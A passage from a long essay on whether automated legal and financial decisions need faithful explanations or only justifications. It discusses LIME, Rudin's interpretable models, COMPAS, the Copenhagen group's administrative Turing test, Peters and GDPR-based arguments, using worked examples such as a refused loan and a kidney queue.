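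But the clerk only sees the cases the judge has decided, whereas LIME can test the model on invented ones. A clerk who could have the judge decide the same case again with a different shirt would find that the shirt made no difference. The analogy applies better to surrogate models fitted to existing records. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, included race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Such a surrogate could match the original's scores almost everywhere without being faithful to how it calculates them.

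Rudin also argues that if an explanation matched a model everywhere, the bank could discard the model and keep the explanation, so explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere. This is true of surrogates, but the errors may occur in cases unlike Ana's and do her no harm. Her own linear explanation is exact at her present debt and off by about a third of a point at the debt level where she tries to use it. This error matters only because she is trying to reach a threshold.

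Babic and Cohen argue that Ana needs the bank's real reason, not just a respectable one, because people need real reasons in order to plan. They are responding to two other legal scholars. Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank may cite any legitimate reason that is consistent with the data, and Mathilde Cohen (not Babic's co-author) argues that the law rarely requires judges to give their real reasons. Babic and Cohen imagine two navy pilots, Maverick in front and Goose behind. Maverick slows down because of thick cloud but says he did it because the gap between them had grown too wide. Either would be a good reason. The next time they meet thick cloud, Maverick slows down, Goose doesn't, and they may crash.

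Another of their examples shows how a rationalisation can be detected without a confession like the one in Hildebrandt's story about the judge's breakfast. In it, a judge sentences Black defendants harshly out of racism and writes each time that the defendant showed no remorse, a ground the judge never uses against white defendants. Each judgment seems sound on its own, and only a comparison across cases reveals the racism.

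Babic and Cohen accept that human judges may not know their own motives, and that the law can't demand what people are unable to give. They would hold a bank to a stricter standard, because it can choose a model whose workings it can report. This argument holds only where such a model exists and performs the task well enough.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) examine why the law demands reasons. One purpose is to make officials decide more carefully, because they know they will have to defend the result. An explanation produced after the output cannot make a model more careful, though it might make the bank's staff more careful about which model they buy. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find that explanations for the people affected serve one legal purpose well, which is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. This finding is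 not reassuring, because a false explanation can strengthen that authority as well as a true one.

### When a simplification is honest

Several philosophers reply that the critics hold explanation software to a stricter standard than physics. Scientists use the ideal gas law to explain how gases behave, even though it ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) argues that LIME works in much the same way, except that it simplifies another model instead of a part of nature. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives an everyday example. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal, while leaving out nearly everything about how the engine works.

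This shows that simplifying an account does not in itself make it false. It does not show that LIME's accounts are good ones, and the conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) claims only that they aid understanding "when things go well". In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also rejects the demand for strict fidelity, but describes a case where a simplification gave misleading results. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the shortcut. The gas law contains falsehoods too, so something else must distinguish it from the RIVM model.

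The answer from Cardiff University is that an explanation may omit any detail that does not alter the best point of intervention, meaning the change that would produce a different result. By this standard, Ana's linear account does fairly well. It correctly identifies her debt as the thing to change, though it gets the amount wrong by about 170 euros. Ben's account fails because it directs him to his debt when only a higher income would help. An account would fail badly, much as the nitrogen model did, if it omitted a postcode that had raised an applicant's risk score, because it would blame the applicant's finances instead.

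The standard is useful, but to apply it one must know what the real model would do. Physicists can find out where the gas law fails by measuring gases. The bank is in an even better position, because it can run Ana's proposed debt of 10.17 through its own model and see the 29.66 before it writes to her. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that no faithful linear account may exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest estimating how well the account fits the sampled copies and showing that estimate to the user. A bank is idealising if it checks its simplification and describes it as one, but if it sends the same formula unchecked and calls it the reason for the refusal, it is doing roughly what Babic and Cohen accuse it of.

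Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a case in which a post hoc explanation revealed a real flaw in a classifier. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and was right on 94 per cent of messages it had not seen. LIME attributed one of its outputs largely to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data supported this explanation. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism group. The explanation could therefore be checked without relying on LIME, and it reflected badly on the classifier. Later experiments have tested how often such methods find the features that matter.

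People want more from an explanation than accuracy, and their other needs can conflict with it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, warns that explanations faithful to the model may be unusable, while readable ones may have little to do with what the model did. Most applicants would probably prefer the sentence "your debt is too high" to the slope of −2.4, even though the slope is more accurate.

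Even with this defence, the bank's case differs from physics in one way. Scientists idealise gases because they have to deal with gases as they are, but the bank chose its model and could have chosen one that it did not need to simplify.

### What interpretable models can replace

Rudin thinks banks and courts could usually use models simple enough to understand without a post hoc explanation. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules found by a learning algorithm called CORELS were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see that the rules ignore how serious the present crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know that. Short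 rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error.

Rudin's evidence on credit is closer to Ana's case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an interpretable model that adds up separate contributions, and won a prize from FICO. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on these data.

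Many researchers believe that interpretable models must be less accurate. Babic and Cohen cite a mathematical argument by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues that requiring interpretability narrows the choice of models, so the best interpretable model may be less accurate than the best model overall. Rudin replies that limited data usually leaves many different models about equally accurate, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. The two arguments are compatible, since a loss of accuracy is possible but Rudin gives a reason to expect it to be small. Only a comparison on the bank's own records would show how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model would lose in Ana's case.

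A simple model can end up more accurate because people can see what is wrong with it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. For tables of meaningful features such as income and debts, then, the supposed loss of accuracy seems a poor reason to use a black box, at least until someone has tried a simple model. However, Rudin's comparisons are at least eight years old, and some involve her own methods.

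Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of her proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Babic and Cohen prefer a strong presumption in favour of interpretable models to a general ban, which they fear would hold back innovation. For criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept some loss of accuracy to make the reasons for decisions visible. With Savulescu, they have since proposed justifying opaque systems without explaining them.

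An interpretable model removes the need for a post hoc explanation, but a decision based on it still needs a legal justification. A 19-year-old man can see from the CORELS rules exactly why he counts as a risk, and he may reasonably ask why his age and sex should keep him in jail. A simple form also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the model. Babic and Cohen point out that a weighted sum of 10,000 features would not guide an applicant, even if the bank published every weight.

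Interpretable models are harder to build for photographs because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. To classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, the network matches its head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. *SIDE* (2025), a newer method of this kind, gives shorter explanations and maintains high performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but its multi-stage training is complicated. These models are only partly interpretable. A viewer can see which feathers the network matched, but nobody can easily follow how it calculates the similarity of two patches, because it learned that measure from data.

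Text may be the hardest case for simple models. Babic and colleagues suggest that a simple model may work when a few quantities capture most of what matters in the data, but those quantities are hard to find. They think large general-purpose models may not have an equally good simple substitute. A points system can't read a letter Ana sends the bank about her dispute with the phone company. The bank could have a language model extract a few facts from the letter, such as whether she disputed the bill and who won, and leave the decision to a points system. Ana could check those facts against what she wrote, even though nobody could follow how the language model extracted them.

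## The reply that human reasons are no more transparent

Defenders of automated decisions argue that the human mind is a black box too, so a model's opacity gives us no special reason to worry. Before Ana's bank had a model, a loan officer would have read her file and decided. If he refused her, he would have written a sentence or two about her defaults, and nobody would have examined his brain to check that they were his actual reason. The defenders ask why a model should have to pass a stricter test. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who reject this argument, call it "universal inscrutability".

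Some people who make this argument compare humans with machines and conclude that they are about equally opaque. Others argue that the legal duty to give reasons never covered what happens inside a decision-maker. That could be true even if neuroscientists learned to read all of a loan officer's thoughts.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues compare human decisions with those of machines in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). People who judge whether someone will reoffend or repay a loan rely heavily on hunches they cannot put into words. One researcher they quote thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. People also misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A judge who has already settled on the fair outcome may search through the precedents for one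 that justifies it.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour, which treat a thing as physical matter, as a mechanism with a design, or as something with beliefs and desires. "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house" is an explanation of the last kind, and nobody would prefer a list of her brain states. Officials explain their decisions in the same way. Many proposals for AI, however, would require an account of the mechanism. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested delaying deep neural networks in some uses until they could generate a full explanation of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they would accept the kind that people give each other.

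Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces this reply to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if it is, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true. Holding a credit model to a stricter standard than a loan officer is not unfair to the model, but Ana can fairly complain if the bank could have found out what drove her score and chose not to. Babic and Cohen ask more of machines for roughly this reason. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, for two kinds of situation.

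Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) report three experiments which suggest that people do apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. But the experiments can't show whether people expect too much of algorithms or too little of judges and recruiters.

### Parent A

The claim about law comes from *What's in the Box?* (2021), by Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, a group at the University of Copenhagen. The group includes the computer scientist Thomas Troels Hildebrandt, not to be confused with Mireille Hildebrandt. Like her, the group distinguishes causal explanations from legal ones.

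Their example is "Parent A", who stays at home to look after a sick child. Danish law requires municipalities to compensate such parents for lost earnings if the child has a "serious, chronic or long-term illness" and must be cared for at home because of it. The municipality rejects Parent A's claim because the illness is not serious within the meaning of the statute. A proper explanation would name the child's disease, give the test for seriousness, which might be a checklist of symptoms or an official list of diagnoses, and say how this disease differs from those that qualify.

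The municipality would not have to describe the caseworker's neurons, upbringing or training, or the circuits that connect her keyboard to the hard drive. Olsen and colleagues conclude that it should not have to describe the mathematical weighting inside a decision system either. Such an account could be accurate without showing how the statute and the facts lead to the rejection. They compared the law of Denmark, Germany, France and the UK with EU and European human rights law, and found a duty to give reasons in various forms but no demand for full transparency. Officials generally owe fuller reasons when a decision is graver or their discretion is wider. At the other extreme, AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) points out that a driver filmed passing a red light can't reasonably demand a full explanation of the ticket.

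Olsen and colleagues therefore want to apply the human standard to machines unchanged. The agency would remain responsible for every decision, however it reached that decision, and Parent A could question the agency in ordinary language. Olsen and colleagues still regard transparent systems as desirable because they help people trust the technology, but do not think the duty to give reasons requires such systems.

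The comparison with neurology is a good answer to anyone who wants the municipality to publish its model's weights. But Parent A may only want to know whether the caseworker read the hospital's letter, and whether she held it against him that he had applied twice before. The answers would contain no neurology, and they might not appear among the legal grounds. One can ask the same about a model, and the answer would be a list of the facts that affected its output. Danish law also requires the stated reasons to be truthful, and it is not obvious how an agency can meet that requirement if it knows nothing about what affected the output.

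### An administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues would let a system draft decisions and leave the final decision to an official, but they worry that officials may sign the drafts with few changes. If doctors began to recognise a new disease that the statute ought to cover, a system trained only once would keep following the old practice, and a system retrained on decisions it had drafted itself would mostly learn from its own output. Their first remedy is to split the cases at random, so that caseworkers draft some of them from scratch. A senior official finalises all the drafts, and the system learns from the final decisions.

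Their second remedy adapts Alan Turing's proposal of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The "administrative Turing test" works like this:

1. A caseworker and the system each draft a decision on the same case.
2. Both drafts go to a senior official, who does not know who or what wrote them.
3. The official chooses the more convincing draft, considering also how well it explains the decision to the citizen, and finalises it.
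4. The final decision joins the data from which the system learns.

On the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the group stresses that the test is meant to ensure that people and machines working together satisfy the legal duty to explain, not to determine whether the machine thinks.

Olsen and colleagues describe passing their test in two different ways. In their introduction, they would allow algorithmic decisions only when a human cannot immediately tell them from human ones, but in the procedure itself the official picks the better draft. The official's preference seems the more useful measure, because an official might pick a system's drafts every time despite their unmistakably mechanical style, and a system that is impossible to tell from a human might only match a rather poor caseworker.

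If a system kept winning, the result would matter because someone who knows the statute would have compared its reasons with a colleague's on the same facts, without knowing which were the system's. Few human drafts are checked so carefully. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) want to exclude the output of generative AI from administrative decisions. They argue that predicting the next word is different from understanding a text, so such systems cannot reliably identify the grounds for a decision. If officials preferred the system's drafts in this test year after year, and courts upheld the decisions, that charge of unreliability would be hard to maintain, whether or not the system understood the text.

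The test would not show that the reasons in a draft had produced its outcome. Imagine that past caseworkers were harsh towards applicants from one housing estate and that the system has learned to reject them. It drafts a rejection for Parent A, who lives there, and the draft explains in good legal prose that the illness is not serious enough. If the illness is borderline, the caseworker's draft granting the claim may be just as sound, and the official may choose between them on style. As with Babic and Cohen's racist judge, the bias would become apparent only over many cases. Olsen and colleagues also suggest analysing large numbers of past decisions for hidden bias, but that is separate from choosing between two drafts.

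The fourth step adds a risk because the system learns from whatever the official found convincing, which may be a confident tone rather than good reasons. An office that ran the test on every case would also save no drafting time, since a caseworker would have to write a draft for each one, so it would probably use the test on a sample.

The group briefly answers the worry about "retrospective justifications". They expect decisions made this way to be "more authentic" than those made by people or machines alone, because the system can draw on much more of the office's past practice. That might make the decisions more consistent, but it isn't evidence of what produced them.

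### Strangeness and conversation

Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The black box problem revisited*, go further and deny that opacity is a real problem. The designers of a learning algorithm know how it searches for patterns, even if they don't know which pattern it used in a given case. Psychologists don't yet know how the human mind finds patterns, so on this comparison the mind is more opaque than the algorithm.

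Brożek and colleagues think that people are reacting to other things. One is strangeness. We interpret each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires so quickly that other people's decisions seem transparent, but we can't easily interpret a program this way. This might help explain Bonezzi and colleagues' results. Another is that the answers are unexpected. Nobody would question an opaque system that added two small numbers and had been right several million times. But people use machine learning hoping for better answers than they could reach themselves, and those answers tend to be surprising.

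They dismiss opacity too quickly, as their own example shows. In it, an algorithm advises a judge on sentencing a repeat offender. The algorithm might recommend a longer sentence because it has found that highly intelligent offenders without permanent jobs are more likely to reoffend. The offender would gain little from hearing that the designers understand how the algorithm looks for patterns. He would want to know whether his intelligence had lengthened his sentence. That question would be just as serious if the judge's mind were equally opaque.

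In *Transparency versus explanation*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2021) defends post hoc explanations on different grounds, treating an explanation as a move in a conversation. She follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called explanations "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity". Roughly, the person explaining restates the matter in a way the other person can use. Different people need different reformulations, but no one needs access to the speaker's thoughts. A false but soothing letter could also keep a conversation going. Esposito partly guards against this by requiring that explanations let people exercise some control, which Ana couldn't do with a false one.

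Esposito worries that algorithms explain "too much, and too precisely" for law, which is almost the reverse of the usual worry. To challenge a legal decision, a person has to offer another reading of its reasons, so those reasons must allow more than one reading. A person can look for a mistake in a list of formal steps but can't dispute the interpretation, since in her view the machine has not interpreted anything.

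She wrote this in 2021 with formal models of legal argument in mind, and it applies less well to language models, which can write as vaguely as lawyers do. But vagueness alone would not help Ana much. If she argues that "default" in her letter should not cover disputed bills, someone at the bank has to say which reading the bank accepts and defend it.

### Asking people what they considered

Sarid and Ben-Zvi grant that nobody has adequate access to the biochemistry behind human decisions, but they think this is irrelevant because biochemistry could never justify a decision. They agree with the Copenhagen group on this, but differ from it in holding that administrative law is concerned with the official's motivating reasons. People are not black boxes in this respect, they argue, because an official can say what moved her, even if it was a mistake, and others can then scrutinise her answer.

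They admit that people sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not. But they argue that these occasional failures do not make human reasoning mysterious in general, and that the law has ways of dealing with them. American courts can look beyond an agency's official record if someone makes a strong showing of bad faith. Lawyers are also good at criticising officials' answers, because officials think much as lawyers do.

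All this depends on how often people are right about their own reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi mostly appeal to the fact that we normally believe each other, which is evidence of trust, not accuracy. Defenders of the comparison with machines cite "choice blindness" experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

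Machines even have an advantage here, because the bank can rerun its model on an altered file but cannot make a loan officer forget Ana and decide again.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people confabulate but sees an important difference between them and AI, which is that people commit themselves to the reasons they state. A recruiter might say that she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make experience count from then on. Through this process, which philosophers call "mindshaping", a statement that may have been false when she made it becomes a better guide to what she will do.

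Peters contrasts her with a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, a separate explanation program wrongly reports that the model relied on age. The report will remain false until a programmer intervenes, because the explanation program has no influence on the model. A person who gave age as their reason would tend to start relying on it.

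Some evidence suggests that people stick to what they have defended. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, participants who saw the same faces again picked the one they had defended, not the one they had originally chosen. In another experiment, people unwittingly defended the opposite of their own political opinion. Their opinions shifted, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. But sticking to a choice or opinion does not show that people apply their stated reasons to new cases. To support that claim, Peters relies mainly on the observation that people criticise inconsistency but seldom have to. Criticism could equally be rare because people seldom compare decisions.

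Mindshaping also comes too late to help the first applicant. If the recruiter really rejected him for his accent, he gains nothing from her taking experience seriously in future.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones. To settle the matter, the philosopher John Zerilli proposed in later work that explanations of a model should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's reasons predict theirs. Peters discusses this proposal but knew of no study that had made the comparison.

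### The institution's reasons

Slosser and Olsen (2025), two members of the Copenhagen group, answered Sarid and Ben-Zvi in July with *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. They deny that a justifying reason must begin as someone's motive. People's motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision. Administrative law requires an agency to justify a decision, not to explain the motives of the person who made it. A caseworker who has to elaborate on the rejection of Parent A reconstructs the municipality's reasons, not her own. A black-box system that states good reasons as well as people do would therefore meet the legal requirement. Slosser and Olsen add that it might even be preferable, because people tend to fit explanations to their behaviour afterwards.

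This argument is persuasive about the caseworker's private feelings. If she dislikes Parent A but the statute plainly excludes his claim, her dislike changes nothing. The argument is less persuasive about the municipality's own reasons, because that phrase can mean either the reasons it acted on or the reasons it can defend. Sarid and Ben-Zvi anticipated this point, writing that an official reason is not a different type of reason but a way of presenting the motivating one, and that complex bodies can have motivating reasons too. If the municipality decides with the help of a model that marks down one housing estate, that is part of how the municipality decided, so the problem remains even when we consider the institution's reasons instead of the caseworker's.

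Slosser and Olsen also say that institutions must guard against "persuasive, yet false explanations". This warning is in tension with a test in which the most convincing draft wins.

Mireille Hildebrandt agrees with this camp on many points. She uses the example of a judge who had a bad breakfast to argue, as this camp does with the caseworker's neurons, that an account of what went on in someone's head is not a legal ground. Her research project, COHUBICOL, has also called Esposito's article "salient and important".

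She disagrees with the Copenhagen group about whether the existing duty to give reasons is enough. Their system would learn from the municipality's past decisions, using them as a proxy for the correct application of the statute. If caseworkers had read "serious" too narrowly for years, the system would learn that reading, and its drafts would still cite the right section of the statute every time. An experienced official might see nothing wrong because she had read the word the same way for years. Parent A could appeal, but his letter would not tell him that the same reading had been applied to hundreds of other families. Hildebrandt wants people to be able to see and dispute choices like this before they lead to decisions.

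Olsen and colleagues differ less from Hildebrandt than it seems. They write that what needs explaining includes "the biases that lie in the inputs", which is close to her concern. Their test could also serve her purposes, since she would want people to look closely at cases in which the caseworker and the system reach opposite results.

### Holding a system to its stated reasons

Peters's objection assumes that the program that explains a decision cannot affect the system that makes it. He says this is "currently" true and expects it to remain so, because a model constrained by its explainer would lose accuracy and, by Rudin's argument, become redundant. He also compares only a single person with a single system, and sets aside combinations of the two.

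Brożek and colleagues propose a design in which this assumption does not hold. One module learns from past cases and suggests a decision. A second module, built on formal logic, works backwards from the suggestion to try to construct a legal justification for it. If this fails, the second module can veto the decision and have the first generate another, or the two modules can revise the decision together. The reasons therefore affect the outcome, although the second module still searches for them after the first has suggested a decision.

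A veto alone would not answer Peters. The second module could cite Ana's two defaults to justify refusing her, then cite something else to justify approving someone with the same defaults. To hold the system to its reasons, the bank would have to record them and check each new decision against the record. Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refuses anyone with two defaults in the past year, even if they have a steady job. A month later the model approves Clara, who also has two defaults and a steady job, and the check flags a conflict. The bank must now refuse Clara, withdraw the reason it gave Ana, or name a relevant difference between them. If the only difference is their postcodes, the check has also revealed what probably led the model to refuse Ana.

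With such a check, Peters's contrast no longer holds. The system would be bound by its stated reasons, perhaps more reliably than a recruiter who depends on her memory and her colleagues' disapproval. It would lose some accuracy whenever a stated reason conflicted with a useful pattern, as Peters predicts, but the model would not be redundant, because it would still decide everything the stated reasons left open. The administrative Turing test doesn't bind the system in this way, because it adds each signed decision to the training data, where one more text may change the system's behaviour slightly or not at all.

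The check works well for defaults because a program can count them. It would be much harder to apply to Parent A, since someone has to judge whether two illnesses are alike in the ways that make an illness serious. Only the bank, the municipality or a regulator with access to the files can run the check, because Ana will never see Clara's letter.

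## The proposal to justify systems instead of explaining them

Ensuring that a model's decisions follow its stated reasons, as in Clara's case, requires records, constant checks and some loss of accuracy. In their 2026 article, Babic and colleagues say people often don't need to know what caused a model's decision. They would let a hospital or bank use a model that nobody can explain, provided it is reliable and people can justify its decisions.

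Babic and colleagues argue that someone who asks for an explanation expects a motivating reason. Post hoc methods seem to offer one but can't supply it, which is why Babic and Cohen had already called them "fool's gold". A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can work out without examining the model's inner workings. Babic and colleagues still prefer interpretable models where these work, and propose justification for the cases where they don't, such as the analysis of images, genetic data or long health records.

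### Paracetamol and the red sports car

People have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. According to Babic and colleagues, they trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe the regulator cares about their safety. Understanding a system can also make people trust it less. In another example, a simple program allocates donor organs by rules that everyone can read. It weighs all the proper factors, but it also cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

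The comparison with paracetamol suits a model whose success can be measured. For example, Babic and colleagues discuss a Stanford neural network that predicts whether a patient will die within three to twelve months, and a hospital can later count how often it was right. They also ask whether to tell the patient, a moral question that explaining the prediction would not settle. But a trial cannot show that a queue for kidneys is fair in the way it can show that a model's predictions are accurate.

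The red sports car example supports explaining systems at least as well as it supports justifying them, because people found the flaw by reading the rules. A hospital that only looked at who received organs would probably compare patients by age, race and illness, but not by car. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that understanding a system can be enough to justify distrusting it. This is a large concession, because many people who ask for an explanation want to know whether they have reason to distrust the system.

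### Tom's place in the queue

Tom needs a kidney, and an opaque model has placed him low in the queue. Babic and colleagues would answer his complaint with moral reasoning. The hospital should consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good-quality life he would gain compared with other patients. It may also accept limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as never considering a patient's race or religion.

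A list of good reasons for Tom's position cannot show that the hospital respected that last limit, just as it could not show that Yeung and Weller's condition about forbidden factors was met. Deleting race from the data would not show it either, because a model can infer race from other information. The hospital would have to test the model, perhaps by running it on altered files, and in doing so it would be explaining the model after all.

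Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue of 100 patients. The first fifty are White, in their fifties and in poor health. The other fifty, including Tom in place 57, are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. Yet a hospital could say that it treats the sickest first, which is the criterion Babic and colleagues use a little later for a flu outbreak.

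They suggest a different defence, that the hospital might have drawn lots. A fair draw would put those particular fifty patients in front about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so nobody should believe a hospital that claimed to have held one. More importantly, the defence only works if the hospital did draw lots; it isn't enough that a draw could have produced the same queue. Babic and colleagues leave open whether people should judge a decision by its process, its outcome or both. To the extent that process matters, a justification has to include a faithful account of what happened.

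### Why people may write it afterwards, and why software should not

Unlike an explanation, a justification makes no claim about what produced the output, so giving it afterwards does not weaken it. Babic and colleagues add that looking back can improve a justification. Suppose a hospital decides to treat the sickest flu patients, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The hospital can still justify its criterion if the White patients were sicker, but it may not be able to if its measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients.

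To choose between these, however, the hospital has to find out what caused the imbalance. *Accuracy is not all you need!* similarly argues for explainability on the grounds that people who want to improve a decision process typically use explanations to make sure they change the right thing.

Babic and colleagues argue that software should not write the justifications, because facts about the world cannot determine which moral principle a hospital should adopt. They accept that software may work out what most people believe is right, but doubt that this would show what is right. The Moral Machine project collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should save, and its researchers drew moral conclusions from the most common answers. Babic and colleagues object that slavery was wrong no matter how many people supported it.

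This is a good reason to leave the choice of principle to people, but it does not show that software couldn't draft a justification once they had chosen one. The problem might instead be that a hospital could use a language model to produce a fluent moral defence of any queue.

The proposal calls for justifying only some decisions. Nobody needs a justification for each trade a financial algorithm makes, but a patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. In cases between these two, people might receive a justification only if they apply for it.

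### Hadfield's loan officer

Hadfield had already asked for "justifiable AI" in *Explanation and justification*. She writes that if a brain scan showed that a certain region was instrumental in a loan officer's refusal, the applicant would learn a cause of the refusal, which is neither a good nor a bad reason for it. She counts "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" as a valid justification. Her examples of invalid ones include the applicant's race, the lack of a bribe, and a poker game in which the staff used loan applications as chips.

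Babic and Cohen had read Hadfield as letting a bank cite any legitimate reason that fits the data, but this essay requires more. A loan officer who rejected Ana's application because of a poker game could still say, perhaps truthfully, that lending to her was unprofitable. Hadfield would object because she wants to know that the decision was not random and did not depend on illegitimate factors. She accepts that causes matter wherever a rule governs how people may decide, as rules against discrimination do. That exception covers much of what Ana wants to know.

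Hadfield and her colleagues are exploring a licence that would allow an organisation to use an automated system only if its managers could adequately justify the system's decisions. She leaves open whether the managers would need an explainable system to justify them.

### Malgieri's reading of data protection law

In *"Just" Algorithms*, Malgieri (2021) argues that European law already requires organisations to justify automated decisions. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) make the argument most fully in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*. They write that a justification needs a norm and proof that the decision complies with it. They find the norms in Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires, among other things, that organisations process personal data fairly, accurately and only as far as a stated purpose requires. The same article makes organisations responsible for demonstrating their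 compliance. Article 22 prohibits certain automated decisions unless the person's consent, a contract or a law permits them. Malgieri and Pasquale conclude that automated decisions are illegal by default until the organisation justifies them.

Under this reading, Ana's bank would have to show that her data were correct and that each item was relevant to lending. A respectable reason for refusing her would not be enough. Such a duty can also expose a hidden motive. An employer who claims to want the worthiest candidate does not need data about applicants' religion or fertility, and would find it hard to justify collecting them.

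For Malgieri and Pasquale, justification does not replace explanation, because transparency is one of the principles that an organisation must prove it has respected. They admit, however, that explaining an individual decision by a deep network may be nearly impossible. Moerel and Storm, in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, had drawn a stricter conclusion from the same law. They doubt that a company could legitimately hire applicants for having installed their own web browser, even if it found that such applicants make better employees. A company has to know which correlations its system uses before it can defend them, so they infer that the system must not be a black box. If they are right, a company cannot meet the duty to justify without an explanation or an interpretable model.

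Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), on whom Malgieri and Pasquale draw, distinguish an organisation's own goals from the limits that law and ethics place on them. A bank may justify a refusal by its wish to avoid losses, but it also has to show that it respected privacy and fairness. Babic and colleagues' answer to Tom also includes both goals and limits, but they do not say how the hospital would prove that it respected the limits.

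### What applicants to French universities accept

Tajouri and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman to distinguish four ways of defending a system. Its owner can appeal to the science behind it, to norms, to values that the recipient shares, or to arguments that withstand a real discussion with the recipient. Each appeal can serve as an explanation or as a justification. An owner who explains a system by norms reports the norms that its designers actually tried to follow, while an owner who justifies it by norms may cite a norm that played no part in the design.

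They recognise that a company could abuse this freedom. A company that rejects all job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood might say it wants to support the local economy, when its real aim is to exclude poorer people or ethnic minorities.

Their case study of French university admissions includes a similar example. According to a book they cite, regulations forbid universities to select Master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said that it does so in practice. The national platform then records a rejected applicant's level as "satisfactory" and the successful applicants' level as "excellent". This wording hides the fact that the programme broke the rules by selecting on grades.

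Tajouri and colleagues conclude that only a genuine dialogue could convince rejected applicants. Officials defend the undergraduate system as lawful, but families complain that it fails to reward merit, so the two sides appeal to different norms. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons, and universities often send standard replies. Even a good conversation would show only that the applicant accepted the reasons, and she might also accept a skilful false account.

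### The judge who took a bribe

In their main analogy, Babic and colleagues want people to treat models the way an American federal appeals court treats a trial judge. The appeals court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them, then asks whether the judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. The appeals judges may suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but they review the opinion she wrote.

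This is convincing for pure questions of law. In one example, a judge has to decide whether the "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands. It doesn't matter whether she wants to protect wetlands, because anyone can assess her arguments about rivers, shipping and the intentions of the drafters. But appeals courts defer to the trial judge on whether a witness was believable. Readers of the opinion can't easily check that, so they rely on her honesty. A model's score is more like her assessment of the witness than her interpretation of the statute.

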